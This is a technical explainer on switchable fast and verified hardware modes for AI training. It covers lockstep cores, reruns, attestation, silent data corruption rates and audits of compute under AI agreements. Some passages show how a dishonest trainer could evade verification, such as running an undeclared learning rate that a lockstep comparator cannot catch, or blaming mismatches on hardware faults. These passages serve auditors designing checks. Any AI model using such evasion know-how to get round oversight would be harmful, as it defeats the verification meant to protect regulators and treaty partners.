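# Hardware mechanisms for trading speed against verified computation in AI training

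## What is being traded, and whom the check is meant to protect

Training a large AI model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, and the people paying for it want the arithmetic done as fast as possible. Some processors and accelerators (chips built for one kind of work, here the arithmetic of neural networks) let software choose between a fast mode and a verified mode. In fast mode, every execution unit does separate work and nothing checks the results. In a verified mode, the machine gives up some speed to check its results or to leave evidence that somebody else can check. If the units work in pairs and both units in each pair do the same work, throughput halves, and a 54-day training run takes 108 days.

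Whether the check is worth the lost speed depends on who needs it. The company that runs the training wants to know that its chips computed correctly. A regulator, or a rival state that has signed an agreement about AI, wants to know that the company told the truth about what it ran. These concerns are easy to confuse because both involve doubts about a machine's output, but a check that addresses one can be useless for the other.

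### One training step

A neural network is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeats one step many times. In the forward pass, a batch of examples goes through the network layer by layer, and a single number, the loss, measures how bad the predictions are. The backward pass works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The weight update then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, the update is w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small constant.

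Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an error in one step can persist into later ones. In a large job, many chips hold copies of the model, process different examples and combine their gradients before the update. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company ByteDance, points out that this exchange can also rapidly spread one corrupted value across the whole cluster.

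Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies a matrix of inputs X by a matrix of weights W to get outputs Y = XW. If each row of X holds 8,192 numbers, each entry of Y takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, while the simple function that the network typically applies to it afterwards takes a handful of operations. The backward pass needs two more products of the same size, one for the gradient of the inputs (the gradient of Y times W transposed) and one for the gradient of the weights (X transposed times the gradient of Y). The update needs only a few operations per weight, regardless of batch size.

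Chip designers build around matrix multiplication. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, call the matrix unit the "computational heart" of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. In the 2017 model, each unit was a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers and adders that performed 32,768 operations per clock cycle. Ironwood, the 2025 model, has four grids of 256 by 256. A verified mode that repeats the matrix products therefore nearly doubles the computation needed for training, while one that skips them leaves most of the arithmetic unchecked.

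### Hardware that errs, and trainers who misreport

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that the hardware produces without reporting an error or crashing the program. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs (the graphics processors on which most AI training runs), lists the causes as passing disturbances, latent defects in the silicon, ageing circuits, and voltage or frequency settings that push the chip too hard. These faults are accidental, and a random fault in one unit is very unlikely to occur in a second unit in exactly the same way at the same moment, so doing the work twice catches it.

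The other threat is a dishonest trainer, where the trainer is the party that runs the training and controls the machines. The auditor is the outside party that wants to check the trainer's claims. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes what an auditor might want a chip to certify: how much computation a training run used, whether a job was AI training at all, or whether the dataset contained high-risk content. Negative claims are harder to prove, such as a trainer's claim that it did not train a model above some computing threshold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the trainer account for every job in its data centres, until the jobs add up to the chips' total computing capacity over the period. A dishonest trainer can study any such check in advance, and also chooses the program, the data and the machines.

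Two cores that check each other can detect a hardware fault but not a trainer who runs an undeclared program. Suppose a trainer declares that it will update weights with a learning rate of 0.1. For a weight of 1.0 and a gradient of 0.5, the declared program gives 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The trainer instead loads a program with a learning rate of 0.2, and both cores compute 0.90. The comparison circuit raises no alarm because the outputs match, as they should when both cores correctly execute the same program. If a stray particle then flips a bit in one core, causing it to output 0.40, the circuit catches the error immediately, which helps the trainer get a clean run of the undeclared program. The circuit would also fail to detect an undeclared dataset.

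Conversely, a chip can sign an accurate statement of which program it loaded and then get a multiplication wrong. Google's (2025) slides presenting Ironwood rightly list an integrated root of trust and measures against silent data corruption as separate features.

### Three kinds of verified mode

In comparison mode, two or more units do the same work and hardware compares the results. If the results match, no fault hit only one of the units. The oldest form uses duplicated cores, which either split the work or check each other.

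In repeatable mode, the same inputs always give the same output bits. This lets someone else rerun the work, and a match shows that the recorded output follows from the declared program and inputs. The AI company Adept used this to check its own machines. After finding slightly wrong loss values that it could not explain, it ran one deterministic job on every node and waited for a node to give a different answer. For parties that distrust each other, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes rerunning part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust.

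In attested mode, a chip isolates the work and signs a statement of its own identity and configuration. The statement establishes which chip ran and how it was set up, but not whether its arithmetic was right.

Of the three, only repeatable mode bears on both threats, and only if somebody pays for the rerun.

### Hashes, commitments and signed statements

The protocols for catching a dishonest trainer use a few tools from cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the input changes the hash unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Two parties can therefore check that they hold the same large file by comparing their 32-byte hashes of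 it.

A commitment uses a hash function to fix data without revealing it. The trainer picks a random number r, joins it to the data x, and publishes the hash H(r, x). Later it reveals r and x, and anybody can recompute the hash. The trainer cannot substitute different data, because that would require a second input with the same hash, which is infeasible to find. The random number keeps x secret until then. Without it, an auditor who suspected that x was one of a thousand known datasets could hash all thousand and look for a match. A commitment does not show that the data is genuine, because a trainer can also commit to an invented record.

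Training produces many items worth committing to, such as the saved states of the model (checkpoints) along the way. A Merkle root commits to all of them with one hash. For four checkpoints x1 to x4:

```
h1 = H(x1)   h2 = H(x2)   h3 = H(x3)   h4 = H(x4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)           h34 = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

The trainer publishes only the root. The auditor then issues a challenge, an unpredictable request to open part of what the trainer has committed to. If the challenge is for checkpoint 3, the trainer sends x3 with h4 and h12. The auditor hashes x3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the published root. If the trainer had altered x3 after publishing the root, the comparison would fail. The proof stays short as the set grows, because each doubling of the set adds one hash. For about a million items, the proof takes 20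 hashes, or 640 bytes, plus the item itself.

Attestation concerns the device rather than the data. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes standards for such hardware, describes the steps. The device contains a unique key pair, for which the vendor issues a certificate. The device signs claims about its own state. A verifier receives the certificate and the signed claims, checks them against a policy, and grants or withholds something based on the result. If nobody acts on the result, attestation has no effect on security. The claims usually include hashes of the device's software, collected at start-up as each stage hashes the next before running it.

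That chain begins with the root of trust, typically some unchangeable start-up code and a protected key. Nothing underneath checks the root, so the verifier has to trust it. Anyone who extracts the key can sign whatever they like.

Attestation could expose the trick with the two cores, since the program with a learning rate of 0.2 has a different hash from the one with 0.1. But this works only if the signed claims cover the training program, not just the chip's own low-level software, and the auditor knows what the expected hash stands for. On the second condition, the Trusted Computing Group says that a software hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit of the code, and that an opaque hash offers no protection against a state that compels a cloud provider to install compromised software.

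### How often hardware corrupts a training run

The older figures for silent data corruption are rough. Meta found that it affected about one machine in a thousand across its fleet, a figure that *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) repeats. For training, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's experience of one event every week or two in its TPU clusters.

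During a 54-day training run for Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions, according to a table that Lockwood reproduces. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days. This counts only corruption that stopped the job.

Google's figure for a later model uses a different unit, the training step. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the training system immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and hardware had corrupted 6% of those, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall. This is also a lower bound, since a corrupted step with ordinary-looking metrics would not have triggered a repeat.

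The best measurement so far comes from ByteDance, because it checked for errors directly instead of waiting for visible failures. Lei and colleagues built a tool that checks parts of the arithmetic during training and slows it by 0.86%. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the tool found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident every eight days, which is close to the figures from Meta and Google. The agreement is partly luck, because only three of the 18 incidents showed up as visible training failures, and counting only those, as Meta did, would have given a rate six times lower. The rate also fell as ByteDance removed the bad GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second.

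Each of those incidents recurred on the same device, which suggests that the cause is usually a defective chip rather than a cosmic ray. Testing chips before deployment misses many defects. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% emerged around a year after it. Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. When the researchers replayed the workload that had triggered the fault, some GPUs gave a wrong answer every time, and others did so about once in a hundred million replays.

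Faults also occur outside matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic. In that sample, the first error appeared in ordinary matrix multiplication on about 17% of the GPUs, and in attention, normalisation or data routing on others. When the researchers tested the four GPUs with matrix faults, all four multiplied correctly in the 16-bit formats common in training but failed in other formats. Lei and colleagues, however, traced one fault to a matrix unit that failed on a 16-bit instruction. The two teams also differ on memory. Zheng's group rules it out as a source of faults because error-correcting codes protect it, while Lei's group found a flipped bit in GPU memory that the error correction had not flagged. A checked matrix engine would therefore cover most of the work but miss a good share of the faults.

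### What a wrong value does

Sometimes the error is large. Lei and colleagues reran one faulty multiplication whose correct answer was about −8.58 × 10²⁰, and on rare occasions the GPU returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. More often, it seems, the wrong value looks plausible. Tung, Huang and colleagues (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of a datacentre GPU across 63 small programs. Only 1.01% of the silent errors produced infinity or "not a number" (NaN, an undefined result). Training software commonly checks for those two values, but that check would have caught few of the errors in this simulation.

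Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud operator had withdrawn for silent corruption. They found that errors were generally infrequent, but single values could be off by large factors. The damage seems to depend on the run. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, also based on real faulty hardware, found that it varied with how stable the training was to begin with.

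In one case reported by Zheng and colleagues, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in runs 1 and 2, but runs 3 and 4 had no problems. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, at different steps. A software bug would normally fail in the same place, so the engineers eventually suspected the hardware. Teams facing such symptoms often spend days or weeks looking for a bug that does not exist, and meanwhile the job can keep saving corrupted checkpoints.

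The size of the spike is also a poor guide to the harm. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, flipped bits at chosen points in two small language models and compared the largest disturbance during training with what remained at the end. Errors in most of the forward pass caused large jumps in the loss that later steps corrected. Errors in the queries and keys (the values that set how much each word in a text draws on the others) barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. The experiment corrupted 100,000 values in each of 1% of steps, far more than happens in practice, and modelled passing faults where ByteDance saw persistent ones, so its ranking of which errors do the most lasting harm is more believable than the amounts of harm it measured. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*,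 also saw both brief spikes and lasting divergence, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and found that recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked harmful could limit the damage.

Random errors also matter to the auditor because they can make an honest trainer's records look false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that an auditor may fail to reproduce an honest run, since the result can depend on the particular hardware product and its random behaviour. If an honest trainer left errors uncorrected at Google's rate of one corrupted step in 6,700, an auditor who reran 1,000 randomly chosen steps and demanded identical bits would find at least one mismatch about 14% of the time. The same rate limits how many mismatches a dishonest trainer can plausibly blame on hardware. A trainer who blamed it for mismatches in one out of ten rerun steps would be claiming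 an error rate more than 600 times Google's.

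## Cores that either share the work or check each other

A processor core is the part of a chip that fetches and carries out a program's instructions. Comparison mode began with whole cores, in machines where a wrong result could injure somebody. For anti-lock brakes, carmakers duplicated the entire microcontroller (a small computer on one chip), calculated everything twice and shut the system off if the results disagreed. Memory does not need a full second copy, because a few extra check bits per stored word reveal a flipped bit. A core's circuits are too irregular for check bits, so chip designers began to duplicate only the core. Two cores on one chip can also run two programs at once, and the designs in this section allow a choice between doing that and having the cores check each other.

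### The comparator and the switch

*Method and device for switching over in a computer system* (Weiberle, Mueller et al., 2010), a patent held by the German engineering company Robert Bosch, sets out the basic structure. A comparator and some switches sit between two cores and the bus (the shared wiring to memory and other devices). In fast mode, the switches connect each core directly to the bus and the comparator is idle. In comparison mode, the switches disconnect these direct paths and send both cores' outputs to the comparator. If the outputs match, another switch lets one copy through to the bus. If they differ, that switch blocks the wrong value from reaching memory and the comparator raises a fault signal.

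In comparison mode, the hardware copies each input from the bus to both cores, so two healthy cores that start in the same state will produce the same outputs. In this arrangement, usually called lockstep, the cores execute the same instructions on the same clock cycle or a fixed number of cycles apart.

The patent also covers any number of cores, n, with up to n outputs. The switching logic is a function f that assigns each core to exactly one output. With four cores, some of the possibilities are:

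```
all separate          f(1)=1  f(2)=2  f(3)=3  f(4)=4   four outputs, no checks
one pair, two free    f(1)=1  f(2)=1  f(3)=3  f(4)=4   three outputs, one checked
two pairs             f(1)=1  f(2)=1  f(3)=3  f(4)=3   two outputs, both checked
all together          f(1)=1  f(2)=1  f(3)=1  f(4)=1   one output, checked
```

Each output that draws on more than one core also needs a rule for combining the cores' results, and the function and the rules together make up the mode. For two cores, the rule is a comparison. For m cores, where m is three or more, the hardware can treat any difference as a fault, pass on the value that at least k of the cores agree on, or discard the extreme values and average the rest. The threshold k has to be more than m/2, since otherwise two different values could both qualify.

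Three cores can take a majority vote on each bit. If they output bits a, b and c, the voter passes on (a AND b) OR (b AND c) OR (a AND c). If the cores produce 0110, 0110 and 0111, the voter outputs 0110, and the mismatch points to the third core. If only two cores run and they produce 0110 and 0111, the outputs don't show which one is wrong. A pair can therefore stop an error from spreading, while three cores can also correct it and continue. Running three cores this way gives up about two thirds of the throughput, compared with half for a pair.

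The comparator can also fail, and one stuck on "match" would be worse than none. Weiberle and colleagues suggest sending the fault signal over two wires that carry opposite values when there is no fault. If one wire sticks, the two values will eventually be equal, which reveals the failure.

### From a reset to a single instruction

Earlier machines could change mode only by restarting. *Microprocessor with dual execution core operable in high reliability mode* (Grochowski, Rash and colleagues, 2003), an Intel patent filed in 1999, describes a computer with two processor chips that could start up either as independent processors or as a checked pair. Signals between the chips were slow, so a wrong result could overwrite a processor's registers (its small internal stores for values in use) before the comparison caught it. Another machine removed this delay by putting both cores on one chip,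 but those cores could only run as a checked pair.

Intel's design has two cores on one chip that switch modes while running, depending on the kind of code. A special instruction puts each core into a ready state, and the chip enters comparison mode once both are ready. The hardware can also switch modes when a core starts running code from a designated area of memory. A check unit compares the two cores' results before they become permanent, so the chip can discard a bad result and replay the instruction.

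Grochowski and colleagues wanted to check the core of the operating system and the code that controls hardware directly, because an error there can crash the whole machine. They did not think the risk of a wrong pixel or database value justified giving up half the chip to checking.

AI training nearly reverses that ranking. A crash is visible and the job can restart from its last checkpoint, whereas a wrong gradient can go unnoticed. Developers would therefore want to check the arithmetic, but it makes up most of the work, so switching modes by code segment would save much less. If a fraction p of the work runs in comparison mode at half speed and switching is free, the run takes (1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p times as long. The run time therefore increases by 5% when 5% of the work is checked and by 95% when 95% is checked.

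A companion patent filed the same day, *Microprocessor with high-reliability operating mode*, describes duplication within a single core. The core has two clusters of execution units, each with its own units for integers, floating-point numbers (the format used for most AI arithmetic), memory access and branches (jumps to another place in the program). In fast mode, the issue unit sends different instructions to the two clusters. In comparison mode, it sends each instruction to both, and a separate comparator for each kind of unit compares the two results. Designers can leave some units out of the duplication because, for example, a second branch unit takes up considerable chip area, and repeating every load and store could saturate the connection to memory.

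This saves silicon and avoids the work of bringing two cores into the same state. It also checks less, because both clusters depend on the same circuits to fetch and issue instructions. If those circuits supply the wrong instruction, both clusters will execute it and their results will match.

### Arm's split, lock and hybrid modes

In 2018 Arm, which designs processors that other companies build into their chips, brought switchable pairs to the Cortex-A76AE, a fast general-purpose core intended for self-driving cars. Electronic Design's *Split/Lock-Equipped Cortex-A76E Eyes Autonomous Vehicles* traces the scheme to the Cortex-R, Arm's line for real-time control. Stroud (2018) explained in *Evolving safety systems*, on Arm's blog, that fast cores are harder to pair because they are more complex and less deterministic. He added that pairing is optional for a commercial reason, because a permanent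 pair uses two cores and delivers the performance of one.

The cores in such a cluster connect to a shared unit that holds a common cache (a fast store close to the cores) and the links to the rest of the chip. Arm duplicates the logic of this unit as well, which makes three modes possible. For a cluster of four cores they are:

| Mode | Cores | Logic of the shared unit | Cores available to software |
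|---|---|---|---|
| Split | All separate | One copy works, the other is idle | 4 |
| Hybrid | All separate | Two copies in lockstep | 4 |
| Lock | Two pairs in lockstep | Two copies in lockstep | 2 |

In a newsroom article, Arm matches the modes to the car industry's safety levels, which run from A to D. Lock mode is for level D, the strictest, which covers functions such as automatic braking. Hybrid mode is for level B, which covers functions such as lane departure warnings, and Arm combines it with software that tests the hardware. Hybrid mode does not compare one core's arithmetic with another's, so for a training run it is close to a fast mode.

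The cluster cannot switch between its three modes while it is running. According to Arm's (2020) manual for the shared unit, the chip reads the mode from a two-bit input at startup, and every pair in the cluster has to use the same one. The chipmaker decides whether to include hybrid mode when configuring the design, and including it limits the cluster to four cores instead of eight. Stroud suggested that if one core of a locked pair began to fail, the system could pause, split the pair and continue with the healthy core. Under the manual's rules, that would require a restart and would split every other pair in the cluster too.

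Arm's comparators also work differently from Bosch's switch. The primary core's outputs go straight to the rest of the system, and the comparison follows three to six clock cycles later. After a mismatch, the hardware reports the fault but lets both cores continue with unpredictable results, so the surrounding system has to contain any errors. To guard against a broken comparator, Arm duplicates each one and adds an input that forces a false mismatch to test whether the hardware reports it.

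### Twelve cores in pairs or threes

The most fully documented design that switches modes at run time comes from ETH Zürich and the University of Bologna. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (Rogenmoser, Tortorella and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 12 small cores designed for satellites, where radiation flips bits far more often than on the ground. The cores use RISC-V, an open instruction set, and can work separately, as six pairs or as four trios. Software can configure each group independently, so some cores can check each other while the rest do separate work. The researchers laid the design out for a 22-nanometre manufacturing process and measured its speed in simulation, at 430 MHz.

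Each pair has a main core and a helper. If their outputs differ, the checker blocks both and signals an error. In a trio, a majority vote decides each output bit and the group keeps running. The grouping is interleaved, so core 0 pairs with core 6 rather than core 1. This keeps the group numbers consecutive from zero, so parallel programs that divide work by core number need no changes.

The main benchmark multiplies two 24 by 24 matrices. The cluster performs 1,160 million operations a second with all cores separate, 617 million in pairs and 414 million in trios. Pairs keep 53% of the full speed and trios keep 36%. These are slightly more than a half and a third, probably because fewer active groups compete for the shared memory. On a Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing calculation, the speeds are 989, 531 and 385 million operations a second.

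Rogenmoser and colleagues also tried the same check in software, with cores repeating each other's work and comparing results at the end. This gave 576 million operations a second with cores in pairs and 351 million in trios. Pairs were about 7% slower than with the hardware checker. Trios were 11% slower according to the paper's text, but 15% slower when calculated from its figures. Most of the slowdown from checking comes from duplicating the work, and the dedicated comparator saves only a little time.

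#### Recovering from an error

After a mismatch, the faulty core has to return to a correct state. A trio does this in software in 363 cycles. All three cores first take 247 cycles to write their registers to memory through the voters, which pass on only the majority values. They then take 116 cycles to load those values back. A pair has no majority, so without extra hardware it has to restart the program.

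On every cycle, the hardware version copies the main core's registers and program counter into a separate backup with its own error-correcting code. A mismatch between the cores blocks further copying, so the backup still holds the last state on which they agreed. The hardware then clears the cores, halts them and restores their state from the backup in 24 cycles, or 56 nanoseconds. This works for pairs of cores as well as trios.

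With software recovery, the cluster occupies 0.612 square millimetres, 1.3% more than the same cluster without any redundancy. The backup hardware raises that to 0.660 square millimetres, 9.4% more than the cluster without redundancy. The checkers and voters are a small part of this, while the backup store and its controls take up 79% of the added unit. For comparison, Rogenmoser and colleagues cite a trio of Arm cores that needed 2,351 cycles to recover and 27% more area, although the 27% is relative to a single core rather than a cluster.

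Backup hardware also changes whether pairs or trios are the better choice. The researchers put the worst case in low Earth orbit at 100 to 150 faults a day, and recovering from 150 faults at 24 cycles each takes about 8 microseconds. In their model, pairs with the backup outperform trios until faults reach about 30 million a second, because six pairs get more done than four trios.

Rolling back relies on the fault having passed. The faulty GPUs that ByteDance found kept failing. If one core in a pair had a defect like that, the pair could roll back, hit the same broken circuit and disagree again. A trio could keep outvoting the bad core, but it would have no protection against a second fault until somebody replaced that core.

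The researchers ran 7,717 simulations of the matrix benchmark on cores grouped in trios with software recovery, and flipped one randomly chosen register in each simulation. Every run finished successfully. 12% of the flips triggered a recovery, and the researchers concluded that the others had no effect on the program. The tests covered registers inside a core but not memory.

#### Changing mode

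A program that normally runs in fast mode can enter a checked section, and a program that normally runs in comparison mode can enter a fast section. The costs in clock cycles are:

| Change | Pairs | Trios | Pairs with backup | Trios with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a checked section | 534 | 410 | 397 | 310 |
| Leave it: main core | 22 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Leave it: helper cores | 147 | 165 | 184 | 182 |
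| Enter a fast section | 134 | 82 | 125 | 82 |
| Leave it | 373 | 311 | 183 | 94 |

The abstract's claim of fewer than 400 cycles for entering and leaving a checked section is true only with the backup hardware. Joining cores takes longer than separating them because the helpers first have to save their own work and then copy the main core's state. Cores that have been running in lockstep already have the same state, so they can separate without these steps.

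This overhead is small if the section is long enough. At 617 million operations a second, the 24 by 24 matrix product takes about 19,300 cycles when the cores run in pairs. Without the backup hardware, the main core takes 556 cycles to enter and leave a checked section, which adds about 3%. A 500-cycle section would more than double in length. These cycle counts probably don't apply to a server processor or a GPU, because each core in these pairs has only 31 general registers to restore and larger processors have far more.

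### Errors that pass the comparator

Comparing the two cores' outputs catches a fault only if it affects the cores differently. A brief dip in the supply voltage can upset both in the same way at the same moment, and the comparator will then pass the wrong result. Engineers call this a common-mode or common-cause fault.

One remedy is to run the second core slightly late. In lock mode, Arm's design delays the second core's inputs by two, three or four cycles, as the chipmaker chooses. It also delays the first core's outputs before the comparison so that the two cores' outputs line up. Suppose the delay is two cycles and the voltage dips in cycle 100, when the first core is on step 100 of the program and the second is on step 98. The first core completed step 98 correctly before the dip, so if the second core gets it wrong, the outputs for that step differ and the comparator signals an error.

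Delaying the second core does not help if the cause of an error persists. If both cores have the same design error, the second produces the same wrong result two cycles after the first. A supply voltage that is permanently too low could have a similar effect on a circuit that is equally slow in both cores.

For such faults, the two halves need different designs, which are hard to combine with lockstep. Arm requires both cores of a pair to be identical because it compares them cycle by cycle, and two different designs would take different numbers of cycles to run the same program. With different designs, only finished results can be compared. Stroud describes a version for cars in which two independent applications run on separate cores or virtual machines and another processor, with its own clock and power supply, compares their results. This makes the system more complicated and the checks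 coarser. Different designs may also round numbers differently. The Bosch patent allows for a comparator that ignores the least significant bits or accepts a tolerance, but errors that small will then pass too.

SafeDE, a research design that Rogenmoser and colleagues review, runs two copies of a program on separate cores and stalls the trailing copy to keep it at least a set number of instructions behind the other. According to the review, SafeDE is unsuitable for parallel programs and for programs that exchange data with outside devices. Those limits would rule it out for large-scale training.

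Faults outside the compared region also go undetected. If memory returns a corrupted number, both cores compute the same wrong answer from it. Rogenmoser and colleagues assume that error-correcting codes protect memory. In Arm's design, both copies of the shared unit use the same memory arrays, with such codes on the arrays that affect results. Neither design would have caught ByteDance's flipped bit in GPU memory, which error correction had missed. The larger gap for AI training is in the matrix engines, which do nearly all the arithmetic. If they sit outside the compared region, lockstep cores would check the program that assigns the work but none of the multiplications.

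A wrong program, such as one with an undeclared learning rate, also passes the comparator, and adding a third core or a different design does not prevent this. Two independently written programs, as in Stroud's scheme, could expose a programmer's mistake in one of them, but a dishonest trainer can supply both. Rogenmoser's cluster counts how often the cores disagree and lets software read the counts, but an auditor would learn little from them because a count of zero is just as likely for the undeclared program as for the declared one.

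## Bringing the cores into step when the mode changes

A comparator treats any difference between two cores as a fault. Cores that have been running separate programs hold different values in their registers and caches, are partway through different instructions, and respond to different interrupts (signals that make a core pause its program to deal with something urgent). A switch into comparison mode therefore has to remove every difference that could reach the cores' outputs.

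### Entering comparison mode

In Bosch's design, a core requests a mode switch by executing a special instruction or accessing a reserved memory address, and an external signal can also request one. One version uses bit patterns that the processor's instruction set leaves undefined. An extra stage in the core's pipeline (the series of stages that each instruction passes through) detects the pattern, alerts the switching unit and substitutes a "no operation" instruction, which only moves the core on to its next instruction. Programmers can therefore keep their existing compilers.

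Two cores rarely make the request at the same moment. Weiberle and colleagues handle this with a state machine, a circuit that is always in one of a few fixed states:

```
state             event                          next state
fast              core A requests a switch       A waits for B
fast              core B requests a switch       B waits for A
fast              both request at once           synchronising
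A waits for B     core B requests a switch       synchronising
B waits for A     core A requests a switch       synchronising
synchronising     synchronisation ends           comparison
comparison        a request to switch back       fast
```

The switching unit halts the first core to request a switch. If core A reaches its switch instruction in cycle 1,000 and core B in cycle 1,700, A is idle for 700 cycles, which may be longer than the synchronisation itself. If B's program never reaches a switch instruction, A waits indefinitely. When the program flow doesn't show when a switch is due, software can interrupt the cores involved, and their response to the interrupt starts the preparations.

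After a reset or a power failure, the machine always starts in fast mode. A reset during a checked section would therefore leave the comparator off until software turned it back on.

The patent's flowchart gives the order of the work. The right-hand column shows what could happen if the designer left a step out:

| Step | What happens | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block interrupts | Neither core responds to outside signals | An interrupt pulls one core into other code during the preparations |
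| 2. Clear caches | Each core marks its cached data as invalid | One core finds a value in its cache while the other waits for memory |
| 3. Empty write buffers | Pending writes go out to memory | A write from one core's old program appears during the comparison |
| 4. Flush pipelines | Both cores run a series of "no operation" instructions | The cores carry old instructions into comparison mode |
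| 5. Switch | The cores execute the switch command | The cores stay in fast mode |
| 6. Match registers | Both cores load the same values, before or after step 5 | The cores compute with different numbers |
| 7. Match interrupt settings | Each signal will now reach both cores | One core responds to a signal that the other never receives |
| 8. Allow interrupts | Both cores respond to outside signals again | The cores ignore the rest of the system |

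Some of these steps interfere with each other. Clearing the caches in step 2 removes any stored instructions, so the cores have to fetch the "no operation" instructions for step 4 from memory. Weiberle and colleagues place that sequence at the start of a cache line (the block of memory that a cache loads at once), so that the transfer finishes before the switch command. The cores also enter comparison mode with empty caches, and the slow memory accesses that follow are a delay caused by the switch, even if they aren't counted as part of it.

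The interrupt settings need care because the two modes want opposite things. In fast mode, each interrupt should go to one core only, so that the two cores can handle different interrupts at once. In comparison mode, both cores have to receive every interrupt at the same moment. Each core's interrupt controller has a mask with one bit per source, where a 1 blocks that source. With four sources, the masks might be:

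```
                 core A    core B
fast mode         0011      1100
comparison mode   0000      0000
```

To save time, a central register holds the comparison mask, and hardware copies it to both controllers during the other steps. Another version has a single controller with three sets of settings, one for each core in fast mode and one for both in comparison mode. The controller switches between sets when the mode changes, without copying anything.

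The switching unit also has to determine when synchronisation has finished. The cores can signal that they are ready, the unit can monitor them, or it can wait for a fixed time. A fixed wait needs the least hardware, but it has to be long enough for the slowest case, so every switch takes that long.

### One stale register

Suppose step 6 misses one register, which holds 7 in core A and 9 in core B. The difference does no harm if the program overwrites that register before using it. But if the program first stores the register to memory, core A sends 7, core B sends 9, and the comparator reports a fault although both cores are healthy. This could happen thousands of cycles after the switch, when it would look like a hardware error. A design that restores both cores from one backup would remove the difference as a side effect, but its log would still show a fault that never occurred.

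Stale registers could do more damage in a trio. If the three cores hold 0011, 0101 and 1001, the majority vote on each bit gives 0001, which none of them held, and that value goes to memory. If both helper cores hold the same stale value, they outvote the main core.

Comparison mode checks only the work done after the switch, so it can also miss an earlier error that the switch copied to both cores. For example, if a particle strike in fast mode changes a register in the main core from 8 to 12, the switch copies the 12 to the partner core and the comparator finds no difference.

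### Returning to fast mode

Turning off the comparator does not separate the cores. Both are still at the same place in the same program and would continue to execute the same instructions. Each core therefore reads its own identification number and branches accordingly:

```
n = number of this core
if n = 0:        continue with program A
else if n = 1:   continue with program B
else:            report a fault
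```

Angerbauer, Boehl and colleagues (2008), in *Method and Device for Separating the Processing of Program Code*, store this number in a status register or one of the interrupt registers. The core can also use it to jump directly to an address reserved for that core. If the number matches none of the expected ones, the system treats its state as undefined. Without this check, a core with a corrupted number could continue into whatever code came next.

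The cores should read their numbers only after the comparator is off. The numbers differ by design, so in comparison mode they would cause a mismatch as soon as they affected an output.

The clock frequency can change along with the mode, and *Method and device for controlling a computer system* (Weiberle, Mueller and colleagues, 2009) describes two opposite ways of doing this. The first raises the frequency in comparison mode by just enough to make up for the throughput lost to pairing, for example from 200 to 400 MHz if pairing halves throughput. A program then takes equally long in either mode, which makes scheduling easier. But cores that can run at 400 MHz could do so in fast mode too, so this design equalises the modes by running fast mode slower than it could, and fast mode's remaining advantage is lower power consumption. The second lowers the frequency in comparison mode, because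 slower circuits are less prone to transient errors. Halving the frequency on top of pairing would leave a quarter of the full throughput.

### When a switch pays for itself

Restarting the cluster avoids most of this coordination. *On-Demand Redundancy Grouping* (Rogenmoser, Wistoff and colleagues, 2022) describes a six-core forerunner of the 12-core satellite cluster. Its cores work separately or in two groups of three. Changing the mode requires writing to a few registers and rebooting the cluster, presumably so that all the cores start from a known state. Rebooting and reconfiguring take fewer than 40,000 cycles, or 160 microseconds at 250 MHz. At 100 switches a second, that is up to 1.6% of the time, consistent with the paper's figure of under 2%.

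In their simulations, three programs ran between 2.63 and 2.96 times as fast on six separate cores as on two trios, where the theoretical limit is 3. A task that doesn't need checking can therefore gain from a temporary switch to fast mode, provided it is long enough. Let C be the number of cycles the task takes in comparison mode, s the speed-up in fast mode, and R the cost of switching to fast mode and back:

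```
time in fast mode        C/s
time saved               C − C/s = C(1 − 1/s)
switching pays when      C(1 − 1/s) > R
```

With a threefold speed-up, the task has to take more than 1.5R cycles. With pairs and a twofold speed-up, it has to take more than 2R, because splitting a pair frees only one extra core.

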